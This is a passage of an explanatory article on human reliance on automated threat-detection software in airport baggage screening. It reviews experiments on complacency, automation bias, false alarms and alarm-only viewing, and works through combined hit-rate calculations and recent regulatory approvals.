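where $q$ is the chance that the image shows a threat, $\Delta h$ is how much a full search improves the chance of finding it compared with a glance, $L$ is the harm that finding it would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the extra time.

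In the million-bag example, one of the 899,992 bags without an alarm holds a threat. Suppose a glance takes one second, a full search takes six, and the full search raises the chance of finding the threat by 50 percentage points. Fully searching all these images would take an extra 1,250 hours and find half a threat on average, or 2,500 hours for each additional threat found. That would be worthwhile for a bomb, but perhaps not for a small pocket knife. Images with an alarm show a threat 81 times as often as those without, so a screener who is short of time should spend most of it on them.

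This calculation does not entitle screeners to set the norm themselves, because a screener facing a queue feels the delay from every extra second, while passengers would suffer most of the harm from a missed bomb. The airport and its regulator have to decide how thoroughly screeners should search images without an alarm before anything goes wrong.

Once the norm is set in advance, researchers can measure checking directly instead of inferring it from missed errors. Merritt and colleagues review eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. These measurements address the objection that the concept is circular, but they don't show how much looking would have been optimal.

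For assisted viewing, a reasonable norm is that screeners search an image without an alarm as thoroughly as they would if the lane had no software. An airport could test this with staged threats that the software is known to miss. If screeners found 79 per cent of them with the software off but 60 per cent with it on but giving no alarm, reliance on the software would be a likely cause. If they found 79 per cent both times, the misses would be ordinary human error.

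The complaint about blame still applies, because the three conditions don't establish who is at fault when a screener falls below the norm. The queue may be too long, or the display may draw attention to the wrong place. Investigators often use the word "complacency" more loosely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005, and listed "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 per cent of them. Aerossurance raises the possibility that this had become a convenient label. Managers can learn little about what to change from a category that broad.

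### The 1993 experiment

The first attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory failed. Prinzel describes the study, in which Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people perform a simulated air traffic control task, some with an automated aid that helped resolve potential collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session. Participants responded more slowly to the first failure but faster to the second.

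Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that the task had been too simple, because real pilots do several things at once. Their 40 participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

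The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it dealt with, which corresponds to a hit rate in baggage screening. Reliability was always 87.5 per cent (14 of 16 malfunctions) for one group and always 56.25 per cent (9 of 16) for another. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose routine varied in reliability. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed.

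Prinzel mentions that the researchers also blamed the earlier null result on a relatively short session. That explanation is weak, since the earlier session lasted two hours, as long as their own four sessions combined. The number of tasks is a better explanation, and they tested it directly.

By Prinzel's account, the group with constantly low reliability did as badly as the group with constantly high reliability, although its routine missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions and clearly needed watching. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people become too trusting of machines because they work so well. It fits better with the researchers' conclusion that consistency matters more than the level of reliability. It also makes a purely rational explanation less plausible, although the participants may have cared more about the tasks they did by hand.

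The experiment is open to Moray and Inagaki's objection because it measured missed failures, not how often people checked. It shows convincingly that the pattern of a machine's reliability affects how well people catch its errors, but not how far any group's checking fell short of the best possible.

### Replications and the 2010 synthesis

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison in 1997 with the automated task in the centre of the screen. People still monitored it poorly when its reliability stayed at 87.5 per cent, so the earlier result was not just due to the gauges being off to one side. This suggests that screeners may not search an image properly even when it is directly in front of them.

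Later work disagrees with the original experiment about the effect of the automation's level of reliability. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who did the whole task by hand. The consistency and level of reliability may both matter, and their relative importance probably depends on the task.

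Researchers have also asked whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students first filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation. Those who scored high on "complacency potential" did worse both at monitoring the automated system and at tracking, which they did by hand. If complacency had only shifted their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their tracking should not have suffered. Scores for complacency potential also correlated strongly, at 0.71, with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The scale may therefore partly measure general inattention.

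Merritt and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 475 people online. Attitudes to monitoring correlated moderately (−0.42) with hypothetical complacency, which they measured by asking people how often they would check the automation in various imagined situations. Both measures came from people's answers, not from observing how they actually monitored automation.

Complacency may not require any particular attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a neural network model that reproduces the basic effect, including the influence of variable reliability. The model has no feelings of self-satisfaction, so the old definition is not needed to explain the laboratory results.

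The most influential synthesis is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). It explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. When manual and automated tasks compete for attention, people favour the manual ones, which can be rational if the automation is very reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

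It is uncertain how far this applies to screeners. A screener's job looks like a single task, and participants in 1993 did well when monitoring was all they had to do. But they had failures to find in every session, while a screener might work for years without meeting a real threat that the software has missed. A screener using assisted viewing also has competing demands within each image, because they have to make a decision about a coloured box and still search the rest of the bag.

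### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and judgement. It can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, the screener clears a threat because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the screener follows a wrong alarm, for example by rejecting a bag because the software marked a clearly recognisable umbrella as a gun.

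In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate the two concepts by the type of machine failure. They test for automation bias with incorrect advice and for complacency with missing advice, in each case at the first failure after a long run of correct performance. By that rule, rejecting the wrongly marked umbrella is automation bias and overlooking an unmarked knife is complacency.

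Other researchers also count the overlooked knife as automation bias, since it is an omission error. Parasuraman and Manzey accept the overlap and treat complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of related phenomena, both dependent on attention. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. For an airport, the names of the errors matter less than their consequences, since a commission error leads to a needless bag search, while an omission error lets a weapon through.

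### Other reasons for a missed threat

A screener's attention can also decline over a shift, with or without automation. This is called the vigilance decrement, and a break helps. Complacency depends on experience with a particular machine, so a screener who is fully rested after a break could still barely glance at images without an alarm. Tiredness alone cannot explain the difference between groups in the 1993 experiment, even though it appeared after about 20 minutes, because all the groups had worked for the same length of time.

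The low-prevalence effect also occurs without a machine, but software can strengthen it. By flagging nine of the ten threats in the million-bag example, the machine makes threats about nine times rarer among the remaining images. A screener might be more likely to miss a threat there because threats are so rare, even without trusting the machine. To separate this effect from complacency, an experiment would have to compare images the software has cleared with images it has never analysed, keeping threats equally rare in both sets.

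A complacent screener trusts the absence of an alarm too much. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust alarms too little. Researchers therefore measure compliance with alarms separately from reliance on their absence. High reliance does not prove complacency. In an experiment reported in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), the aid never missed a target, so people who trusted its "no target" message were always right.

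One person can show both effects. A screener may correctly learn that nearly all alarms are false and that nearly all bags without alarms are harmless.

Distraction is a simpler explanation for a failure to monitor, and investigators should rule it out first. Gawron reports an analysis of 143 aviation incidents between 1986 and 1992, in which distraction by another task was the most common reason for failing to monitor. The analysis counted over-reliance on automation separately.

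### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

People can also miss a machine's errors because they have lost the ability to recognise them. The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer does not know how to automate, which are often the hardest part of the job.

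Operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

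Bainbridge also doubted that people could do the monitoring. Even highly motivated people can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good basis for checking those decisions.

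"Ironies of Automation" warned that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. Its final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

This argument rests on known facts about memory and attention, not on measurements of screeners, and it only partly fits baggage screening. Screeners who see only the images that raise an alarm get constant practice at resolving alarms, because false alarms are common. Bainbridge recognised that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. But these screeners stop practising the search of images with no box on them, a skill they would need again if the software broke down or an airport had to switch it off. They still get some practice in training. Chavaillaz and colleagues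 note that European rules require at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months, and that computer-based training typically gives no automated help.

A screener who has lost this skill may search the whole image, look straight at a knife and not recognise it. That screener needs practice, and telling them to be more vigilant would not help.

### Four screeners and one knife

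Suppose four screeners at different checkpoints each fail to stop a backpack with a knife in it. Their airports require screeners to search the whole of every image that reaches them.

| Screener | Is the screener there to check the machine on this bag? | Less checking than the norm? | Machine failure missed as a result? | Complacent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna glances at an image without an alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
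| Ben searches an image without an alarm fully | Yes | No | No, he missed it for another reason | No |
| Clara cancels a true alarm after a hundred false ones | Yes | Possibly | No, the machine found the knife | No |
| David never receives the image | No | Does not apply | No | No |

Anna is complacent if a full search would probably have revealed the knife and she searches more carefully when there is no software. If she only glances at every image, with or without the software, she is careless, but automation is not the cause. The same glance might meet the standard at an airport that had told its screeners to leave knives to the software and look for other items.

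Ben did what the airport asked. He may have missed the knife because it was hard to see or because he had lost the skill to recognise it. His miss looks the same as Anna's in the airport's records, although the viewing time would help to tell them apart.

Clara's error, doubting a machine that was right, is an example of the cry-wolf effect. She also fell below the norm if she cancelled the alarm without looking at the marked object. Some definitions of complacency are wide enough to include her. Merritt and colleagues, for example, list failure to act on an accurate signal among its possible results. But using one word for both errors would be unhelpful, because Anna needs to trust the machine less and Clara needs to trust it more.

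David works under alarm-only viewing, and the software cleared the backpack without showing it to him. He cannot have been complacent about a bag he had no chance to check. Anna's glance at least gave her some chance of seeing the knife. An airport that switches to alarm-only viewing could truthfully report that its screeners no longer overlook threats in images without an alarm, even if more threats were getting through.

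The duty to check the machine then falls on the people who choose its threshold, test it and decide whether it stays in service, and they can be complacent too. TSA's lack of a process for checking installed scanners, which GAO criticised in 2019, arguably met the first two conditions. GAO did not show that a threat had got through as a result, so the third is unproven.

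## What experiments found when screeners worked with an alarm

Anna and Clara are fictional, but researchers have measured both of their errors. In a typical experiment, people judge X-ray images of bags on a simulator, which marks some of the images with an alarm. The researchers choose in advance which images get one, so they can count how often participants reject a bag with a true alarm and how often they find a threat that has no alarm.

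Compliance is the share of machine alarms on which the screener also flags the bag. Reliance is the share of bags without an alarm that the screener clears. Both rates mostly reflect harmless bags when researchers calculate them over all images, so the rates for bags that contain a threat matter more for security.

### Bombs inside electronic devices

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues is especially useful because it tested professional screeners and reported both rates separately for bags with a threat. It examined whether passengers can leave laptops and other electronics in their bags if an EDS supports the screener.

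The researchers analysed the decisions of 98 certified screeners from one international airport. Each screener viewed 384 images for up to 15 seconds each. Sixteen images contained a bomb and 32 a gun or a knife, all inside electronic devices. The simulated EDS put a red frame on 12 of the bombs and on 34 harmless images, a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 9 per cent. It never marked a gun or a knife. The screeners knew both rates in advance and practised on 56 images with feedback.

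The researchers assigned the screeners at random to three groups. One group saw the electronics in separate trays and had no alarms. Another saw them in trays with alarms, and the third saw them inside bags, also with alarms. The two groups with alarms responded as follows:

| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Bombs without an alarm cleared | 60% | 82% |
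| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Harmless images without an alarm cleared | 91% | 97% |

The screeners were better than chance at telling true alarms from false ones. With trays, they accepted 58 per cent of the true alarms but only 13 per cent of the false ones. But they dismissed about half of the true alarms overall, and they cleared most of the bombs that the EDS had missed.

### The combined hit rate

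A screener and an aid can find a bomb together in two ways. Either the aid marks it and the screener agrees, or the aid misses it and the screener finds it anyway. If $H_m$ is the aid's hit rate, and $C$ and $R$ are compliance and reliance on bags with a threat, the combined hit rate is

$$H = H_m C + (1-H_m)(1-R).$$

This gives about 53.5 per cent with electronics in trays ($0.75 \times 0.58 + 0.25 \times 0.40$) and 39 per cent with electronics in bags ($0.75 \times 0.46 + 0.25 \times 0.18$), whereas the aid alone found 75 per cent.

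Both combined rates are calculated from the paper's average compliance and reliance. The paper itself describes them as about 25 and 35 per cent lower than the aid's, which fits these calculations fairly well if the figures are percentage points.

The screener and the aid together do better than the aid alone only if the screener finds more of the missed bombs than they dismiss of the marked ones:

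$$(1-H_m)(1-R) > H_m(1-C).$$

With trays, dismissed alarms lowered the detection rate by 31.5 percentage points, and finding bombs the aid had missed raised it by 10. With bags, the loss was 40.5 points and the gain was 4.5. The aid had missed only a quarter of the bombs, so even finding all of those would not have made up for the dismissed alarms.

To compare the screeners fairly with the aid, we also have to look at false alarm rates. The averages in the table imply that the screeners with trays rejected about 9 per cent of harmless images, roughly the same share as the aid marked. They found fewer bombs than the aid did, so for bombs alone they did worse. The screeners with bags rejected only 3 or 4 per cent of harmless images, so a stricter threshold for rejecting an image may account for part of their lower hit rate. Both groups were also looking for guns and knives, which the aid on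 its own would have let through.

When the electronics were in trays, screeners with alarms still found significantly more bombs than screeners without them, but they also rejected nearly twice as many harmless images. The experiment had no unaided group for electronics inside bags, so it cannot show how much the alarms helped there.

The test images help explain why screeners dismissed alarms. All 34 false alarms were on the 48 harmless images that showed an electronic device, so the aid marked 71 per cent of the harmless devices, compared with 75 per cent of the devices with a bomb. Its overall false alarm rate was low because it raised no alarms on the other 288 harmless images, which showed no device. The frame therefore hardly helped a screener decide whether a laptop contained a bomb. Screeners might have complied more with an aid that distinguished better between harmless and dangerous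 devices, even if its overall rates were the same.

### Trust in the aid or a hard image

Huegli and colleagues count an omission error whenever a screener cleared a bomb that set off no alarm, and they conclude that the screeners relied too much on the aid. But screeners also miss bombs when they have no aid, so to find the effect of the missing alarm, researchers would have to subtract the share of the same bombs that unaided screeners miss. If screeners missed 60 per cent of these bombs with the aid and 50 per cent without it, the missing alarm would account for only 10 percentage points.

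The unaided group also saw the electronics in trays, so the paper could have reported this comparison for the four bombs without an alarm. It does not, but its other results allow a rough estimate. The group with alarms found about 53.5 per cent of the bombs and the unaided group found fewer, so the unaided group missed more than 46 per cent. If the four bombs were about as hard to see as the other twelve, the missing alarm explains fewer than 14 of the 60 points. It could explain more if they were easier to see, and less if they were harder.

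A later experiment with easier images supports the idea that difficulty was the main problem. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 99 professional screeners, who each judged 534 images. The simulated EDS again marked 75 per cent of the bombs (48 of 64), with a false alarm rate of 7 per cent. But the bombs were of a kind that trained screeners recognise well, and the three groups of screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of them.

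Even if the screeners accepted every true alarm, those alarms account for only 75 percentage points of the combined hit rate. The other 15 to 18 points must come from the quarter of bombs that raised no alarm, so the screeners found at least 60 to 72 per cent of these. They therefore cleared at most 40 per cent of them, compared with 60 and 82 per cent in the earlier experiment, although the two aids had the same hit rate.

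The later experiment also had bombs in 12 per cent of its images, about three times the share in the earlier one, and 60 per cent of its alarms were true, compared with 26 per cent. The researchers also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates. Difficulty therefore may not explain the whole gap, but the results show that screeners can find most of what an aid misses when they know what to look for.

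Difficulty and trust may also reinforce each other. A screener who cannot tell whether a laptop has been altered may clear it because there was no alarm. Huegli and colleagues favour this explanation and call such reliance rational, because nearly all the images without an alarm contained no bomb. Their trust questionnaire offers little support for the simpler explanation that more trusting screeners check less, since the answers did not correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance.

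Both papers cite the screeners' ability to tell true alarms from false ones as evidence against complacency. This ability shows that they examined the marked objects, but it is weak evidence of how well they searched images without a frame. The guns and knives in the 2022 experiment are better evidence, because the aid never marked them and the screeners with alarms found about as many as the unaided group. Those screeners evidently kept searching the images without a frame, at least for items that they knew the aid could not detect.

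Screeners might become complacent even if only 48 of 80 alarms are correct, although the 2025 paper claims they cannot. In the 1993 flight simulation, participants monitored an automated routine poorly even though it missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions.

### People search less when the aid finds nothing

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) avoids some of these problems by measuring search directly. In the experiment, 45 people with no screening experience examined X-ray images. After a glimpse of the whole image, they could see only a small window, which they moved with a mouse. The computer recorded how much of the image they uncovered before deciding.

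Half of the images contained a gun or a knife. In one half of the experiment, an aid indicated whether it had found a threat, but did not show where. It was right on 85 per cent of the images, with eight false alarms and one missed threat in each block of 60.

With the aid, participants uncovered less of the harmless images and decided sooner. This is direct evidence that an aid can reduce checking. It does not show that participants checked too little, because only about one in 23 images with a "no threat" message contained a threat. The aid missed two threats per person, both near the end of a block, which is too few to show how much the reduced search hurt detection.

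The novices were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3 per cent) than without it (88.3 per cent), mainly because they raised more false alarms on harmless images. Their ability to distinguish threats from harmless bags did not change significantly. They were already more accurate than the aid, so they had little to gain from following it.

Half of the participants had ten seconds per image and the other half had five. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent, mostly because people missed more threats. It did not make them depend more on the aid, although some earlier experiments with stricter time limits had found that effect. A long queue could therefore make screeners miss more threats whether or not the lane has detection software.

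### When most alarms are false

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested whether screeners dismiss more alarms when a smaller share of them are true. They gave 122 screeners either no aid or one of several simulated aids for detecting explosives. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports the results for three aids. The last column below is a calculation for a checkpoint where one bag in 100,000 contains explosives.

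| Aid's hit rate | Aid's false alarm rate | True alarms in the experiment | Alarms the screeners accepted | True alarms at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% | 1 in 24,000 |

The third aid represented a system that an airport switches on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk. The screeners treated its alarms much like those of the first aid, although the first aid found four times as many explosives. The share of alarms that were true apparently mattered more to them than the share of explosives the aid found.

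Compliance was close to the share of true alarms for all three aids. One explanation is probability matching, in which people accept alarms about as often as the alarms are true. But a screener who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one would produce the same match, so overall compliance cannot show whether screeners were judging alarms very well or guessing.

The share of alarms that screeners accept can match the share that are true even when many of their decisions are wrong. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, 26 per cent of the alarms with trays were true, and the screeners accepted about 25 per cent of all alarms, by calculation. But they dismissed 42 per cent of the true alarms and accepted some false ones.

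In the 2020 experiment, too, the screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were not guessing. With the first of the aids, they still dismissed about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect and attribute it to the many false alarms. Image difficulty must also have contributed, because CASRA reports higher compliance on easier targets with the same aids.

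Screeners also dismissed most of the false alarms from the first of the three aids, which produced four times as many as the other two, and the combined false alarm rate was similar for all three. An airport that lets screeners resolve alarms on screen makes fewer needless bag searches, but its screeners also dismiss some true alarms.

### Alarms in the wrong place

An EDS can mark a harmless object in a bag that has a knife elsewhere. The 2025 experiment mainly tested whether such misplaced alarms make screeners overlook the real threat. One group saw false alarms only on harmless images, another only on images with a gun or a knife, and a third on equal numbers of both.

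The screeners with misplaced alarms found fewer knives, by about 8 percentage points according to Huegli and colleagues. In the group whose alarms were all misplaced, only half of the knife images had an alarm, so the loss on those images would be about 16 points if the other half were unaffected. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent.

The group with a mixture of false alarms did no better, although it had half as many misplaced alarms. The researchers suggest that screeners can adapt when a wrong frame always means that a weapon is somewhere else in the bag. At a checkpoint, a wrong frame almost never means that, so the mixed group is more realistic.

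The experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it. At an airport, a screener who rejected the bag because of the misplaced frame would send it to be searched, and the searcher might find the knife. Searches would catch only some of the missed knives, because the screeners recognised most misplaced alarms as wrong and dismissed them.

Better vigilance on images without an alarm would not solve the problem of misplaced alarms. With a misplaced alarm, the screener looks at the image but may stop searching after checking the frame. The researchers could not confirm this because they did not track eye movements.

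### New and experienced screeners

An automated aid helps screeners more if they would otherwise miss many threats. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, experienced screeners detected bombs well without the aid, and it improved their detection only of a harder kind of explosive threat. Screeners with less than a year's experience improved substantially on both kinds. The two groups worked at different airports and differed in their familiarity with automated aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

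The same experiments found that screeners and the aid together detected more threats when bags that set off the alarm went straight to a search than when screeners resolved the alarms on screen. The false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers considered it acceptable for an airport.

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared certified screeners with students with no screening experience. Half of the greyscale images contained a gun or a knife. An automated aid sometimes raised a false alarm or marked the wrong object. Participants could have it show the target's location, only report that there was a target, or give no help. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never used it.

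The students' d′ rose from 1.15 without the aid to 1.49 with it. The screeners' d′ hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.33. These were separate groups of only 15 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit for the screeners.

The aid did affect how readily the screeners rejected bags. Their average d′ and decision criterion imply that the hit rate rose from about 76 to 84 per cent and the false alarm rate from about 6 to 9 per cent. An airport might welcome that change, but it could get much the same result by telling unaided screeners to be stricter. The paper's discussion describes the opposite shift, towards fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which does not fit its own figures.

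The professional screeners accepted 76 per cent of the alarms and cleared 96 per cent of the images without one, compared with 58 and 88 per cent for the students. The researchers suggest that professionals are better at estimating an aid's reliability. They may simply be better at reading the images. A screener who read the images well but ignored the aid would also reject most of those with an alarm and clear nearly all the rest. The aid never missed a threat, so the study cannot show how professionals respond when an aid misses one.

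### Simple and graded alarms

A system that gives only "danger" or "safe" messages doesn't show how confident the software is. Zhou tested whether a graded alarm, which gives more information, leads to better decisions. Eighteen graduate students took part, six each with aids that were right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of images. Each student judged 100 images with each type of alarm, and 30 per cent of the images contained a forbidden item.

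With simple alarms, the students always did better than the aid alone, but the gain in d′ shrank from about 70 per cent with the least reliable aid to 41 per cent with the middle one and 11 per cent with the most reliable. If the threshold were halfway between the bell curves for harmless bags and threats, the hit rate would rise by a smaller percentage than d′, from 70 to about 81 per cent with the least reliable aid and from 90 to about 92 per cent with the most reliable.

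The graded alarm worked about as well as the simple one with the two less reliable aids. With the 90 per cent aid it did much worse, and the students' average d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. In every 100 images, that aid gave these messages:

| Message | Images | Images with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 27 | 24 |
| Warning | 7 | 3 |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 |
| Safe | 57 | 1 |

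A student who rejected every "danger" and "warning" image and cleared the rest would have matched the aid exactly. The graded messages contained all the information in the simple alarm and more, so the loss came from how the students used them. Zhou suggests the extra messages caused stress and confusion.

Each group had only six people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the averages considerably. Zhou also excluded a student who was less accurate than the aid, assuming that the student had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. This is questionable in a study of whether people do worse than their aid, because it removes the clearest example. Zhou did not test students without the aid, so the estimate that they would have had a d′ of about 2 on their own is an assumption.

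The students also tried a form of alarm-only viewing. Zhou did not compare their performance in this mode with the other two, because hiding images changes the task, so the experiment does not show whether students detect more or fewer threats with alarm-only viewing. Students with the 90 per cent aid rated this mode highest, while those with the 70 per cent aid were reluctant to rely on it. Most of the rating differences were not statistically significant.

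### From the simulator to the checkpoint

The exact rates of compliance and reliance probably do not carry over to airports, because threats were far more common in the experiments. In the 2022 experiment, about one in 85 images without an alarm contained a bomb, whereas in the million-bag example, one in 900,000 bags without an alarm contains a threat. Because of the low-prevalence effect, screeners at a checkpoint might clear an even larger share of the threats that the software misses.

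True alarms are also much rarer at a checkpoint, but threat image projection may partly make up for this. CASRA estimates that projected images and covert tests together raise the share of images with real or simulated explosives to 1 or 2 per cent. If an aid detected 90 per cent of both real and simulated explosives and gave false alarms on 5 per cent of other images, about 15 to 27 per cent of its alarms would be true or part of a test. The upper end is close to the 26 per cent in the 2022 experiment. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that projection also gives screeners frequent feedback.

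If the projected explosives appeared without alarms, the effect could be the opposite. Screeners would learn that nearly all the threats they saw at work came without an alarm and that nearly every alarm was false. They might search images without an alarm more carefully but dismiss true alarms more often.

Better software would raise the hit rate only slightly if screeners kept dismissing alarms as often. Suppose the aid in the 2022 experiment had found 90 per cent of the bombs instead of 75, with compliance and reliance unchanged. By the formula, the combined hit rate would rise only from 53.5 to about 56 per cent with trays, and from 39 to 43 per cent with bags, because screeners would dismiss about half of the additional true alarms.

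Screeners might heed alarms more often if better software raised fewer false ones, as the 2020 experiment suggests. CASRA reported in 2021 that some newer two-view systems found more than 80 per cent of explosives with false alarm rates below 10 per cent, and that CT systems might soon have false alarm rates below 5 per cent. But in the million-bag example, even a rate of 1 per cent would produce more than a thousand false alarms for every true one. None of these experiments tested screeners when true alarms were that rare.

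CT images could help more by making threats easier to recognise. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* predicts that accuracy will improve when screeners can rotate the image of a bag and reduce the overlap between objects. If screeners in the 2022 experiment made errors mainly because the images were hard to interpret, this kind of display should make them better both at accepting true alarms and at finding threats without an alarm.

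Evidence on this is still limited. In *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018), screeners who were used to two-dimensional images performed comparably with three-dimensional ones without extensive training. CASRA's *Science Security Newsletter 35* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which 51 hold baggage screeners judged bags in either two or three dimensions, with the same image quality. This is a fairer comparison of the displays, but every bag had triggered an alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether CT helps screeners find what the software missed.

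The guns and knives experiments cover similar items to APIDS, but their aids were also simulated. In both the 2022 and 2025 experiments, X-ray experts placed the frames by hand. A real algorithm has its own pattern of errors, and the combined hit rate depends heavily on whether it misses the same threats as people. A second look is valuable if the software overlooks objects that a screener would recognise at once, but it adds very little if both fail on the same images, in which case $R$ is close to 1.

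## When the screener sees only alarmed bags

Alarm-only viewing removes the second look at images that raise no alarm. Reliance is then 100 per cent by design, so $R = 1$ and the formula for the combined hit rate shrinks to

$$H = H_m C.$$

Here $H_m$ is the software's hit rate and $C$ is the share of true alarms that the screener accepts. Because $C$ cannot exceed 1, even a perfect screener cannot find more threats than the software does. The screener's job is to cancel false alarms, which saves staff and passengers needless searches, but each true alarm the screener cancels lowers the combined hit rate.

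### Hold baggage

Airports have long screened hold baggage this way. *Luggage Screening Standards Prove Their Value*, an article that the US standards agency NIST published in 2013 and updated in 2025, reports that nobody at US airports gets involved until the software flags a suitcase.

ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025) notes that clearing hold bags without a screener seeing them can significantly change the screener's role. It recommends reviewing the job and running a trial before making the change.

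Screeners see only alarmed bags mainly because there are too many bags for them to view every one. US airports screen around a million checked bags a day, which would take almost 1,700 hours to view at six seconds each. Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands began using a new Smiths Detection system for hold baggage in July 2026, and it can process more than 1,800 bags an hour, according to Passenger Terminal Today. Three screeners would have to work without a pause to view that many images. If the software flagged 10 per cent of the bags, one screener could view each hour's alarmed images in 18 minutes.

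Hold baggage screening is only a partial precedent for cabin baggage screening. Passengers cannot reach a knife in the hold, so the software there mainly has to find explosives. For cabin bags, it also has to find weapons, which requires APIDS, a newer and less proven kind of software.

The long use of alarm-only viewing also provides little evidence of how many threats it misses. If an EDS clears a bomb that then fails to explode, or that its owner never sets off, the airport may never find out. Bombing attempts are so rare that years could pass without an explosion under a wide range of hit rates.

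### Cabin baggage

Cabin baggage is at an earlier stage. Passenger Terminal Today reported that Frankfurt Airport, which was already using APIDS in January 2026, leaves the final decision about each detected item to its security staff. This could be either assisted viewing or alarm-only viewing, because staff decide what to do about alarms in both, and the report does not specify whether they also view images without alarms.

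In April 2026, Smiths Detection announced that European approval of its APIDS "clears the way" for alarm-only screening at checkpoints. SeeTrue had made a similar claim in January for its own software, which works with CT scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan. Both companies describe what an airport could do with their products, but each national authority decides whether to allow alarm-only screening.

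Italy made such a decision in July 2026, when its civil aviation authority certified the Smiths Detection software for all Italian airports, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*. The authority's own evaluation found that the software detected items as well with two types of tray as with the manufacturer's reference tray. The article describes the software as enabling alarm-only review but does not report that any Italian airport has introduced it.

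The United States has tested alarm-only viewing at a working checkpoint. In June 2026, SeeTrue reported that TSA and a Department of Homeland Security laboratory had demonstrated its "image on alarm only" software in a field assessment at Nashville. The assessment followed a May 2023 evaluation agreement, laboratory tests and a demonstration in Las Vegas. SeeTrue did not say in the announcement whether somebody still viewed the images of bags without an alarm as a precaution.

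Canada's screening authority, CATSA, is testing alarm-only viewing for cabin bags at its own test facility and working with the transport ministry to start a trial at an airport, according to its *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026). CATSA expects the approach to focus officers' attention on higher-risk images and make detection more consistent. It has also collected data from an APIDS on a multi-view X-ray machine at Toronto Pearson Airport since December 2025, and is reviewing the system's detection performance and false alarm rate.

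None of these announcements reports that an airport routinely uses alarm-only viewing for cabin bags, but the approvals and trials suggest that some airports soon could.

### The case against relying on the screener

An airport that introduces alarm-only viewing can still truthfully say that a trained person makes the decision on every suspicious bag. Critics can argue that this human check is weaker than it looks, for five reasons:

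1. The software misses some threats.
2. Nobody looks at the images of the bags it clears.
3. Nearly all of its alarms are false.
4. People who see many false alarms start to dismiss true ones.
5. Screeners who no longer search unmarked images lose the skill.

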